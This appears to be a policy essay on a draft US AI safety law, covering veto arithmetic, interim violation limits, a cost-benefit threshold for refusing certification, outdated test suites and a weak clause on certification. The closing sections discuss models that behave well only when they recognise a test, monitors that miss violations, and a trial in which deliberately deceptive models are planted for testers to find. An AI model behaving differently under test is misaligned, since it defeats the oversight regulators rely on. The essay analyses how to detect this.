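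Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, so even a united party would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### If nobody meets the standard

Suppose that in October 2028 every new frontier model still breaks rules 8 times in 10,000 tasks. Clause 4, which copies the EPA's suspension of the exhaust limits, would let developers release these models under the interim limit of 10. The EPA's suspension gave Americans another year of somewhat dirtier cars, and experts expected little extra pollution. But if one of the new models were far more capable than its predecessors, a single violation could do irreversible damage.

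Judge Leventhal thought that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. For AI the answer could be the opposite. Suppose refusal costs developers and users $50 billion, while releasing the models could cause $10 trillion of harm. Refusal is the better choice if the chance of that harm is more than:

$50 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.5 per cent

Experts would disagree about whether the real chance was above or below this, and a regulator under pressure in the last week before a deadline is badly placed to decide. Congress should decide in advance by limiting the interim standard to models no more capable than those already on sale. A more capable model would have to meet the full limit before it could be sold. Testers would need to measure capability themselves, since a developer could gain by understating it.

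Refusing a certificate would not close down the industry, because developers could go on selling their existing models. Leventhal thought no regulator would carry out a threat to close an industry down. The change also removes his worry about punishing the leader, because a developer that had prepared and met the limit would be the only one allowed to release a better model.

However, open-weight models are only about four months behind, so some could overtake the frozen American models during a six-month freeze, at least abroad, where clause 7 doesn't apply. Congress would probably face strong pressure to end the freeze early.

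### If the method is out of date

Carmakers had four or five years to meet the emissions limits set in 1970. The draft gives AI developers fifteen months, which is quick for a law. But the median leading AI model has kept its lead for only about seven weeks, so about nine models could lead in turn before the full limit applied.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because training methods outlast models. Developers have used human ratings to train chatbots since 2022, for example, through many generations of models. Clause 2 also allows any method, so if someone finds one that needs 2 per cent more computing instead of 15, every developer can switch to it, whereas a law that named the original method would make them keep using it.

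The test is more likely to become outdated. If it consists of tasks that take a person a few hours, it may reveal little about agents that work for weeks or in groups of hundreds. The number of tasks will also change. Under a limit of 3 serious violations per 10,000 tasks, agents that do a million tasks a day could commit 300 violations daily and still comply. At ten million tasks, they could commit 3,000. Exhaust limits had the same gap because they capped grams per mile but not the number of miles driven.

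This is why clause 8 treats the tasks and the limit separately. To change the limit, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and justify its decision, which often takes more than a year. Khan defends this process because it makes it harder for companies to shape the rules and lets them plan ahead. The panel could replace tasks much faster, provided it first tried the new ones on already certified models and checked that they scored about the same. This check would work for replacing tasks developers had learned to pass, but certified models might rightly fail tests for a new kind of danger, so the panel would need an emergency power to add such tests for a few months while the agency revised the rule.

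### The weakest clause

Clause 6 is the weakest because a certificate means little if models behave well only when they recognise a test. Checking real use helps with models that run on a developer's own servers, but only after release and only if the monitor detects the violations. For open-weight models, checking after release is too late.

A trial before October 2028 could show whether the tests deserve this much trust. Researchers could secretly train ten models to behave well only in tests, mix them with ordinary ones and ask the testers to find them. Even if the testers caught all ten, their true miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Catching all of 100 such models would lower that limit to 3 per cent. The planted deception might still be easier to find than deception that develops in ordinary training.

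Researchers would therefore also need to monitor ordinary models from several developers through months of use. If the models that did better in the tests also broke fewer rules in use, and the rates in testing and in use stayed within a factor of two of each other, the regulator could defend its certificates in court. If not, Congress would do better to require the training method, along with monitoring, and set an early date for replacing it.
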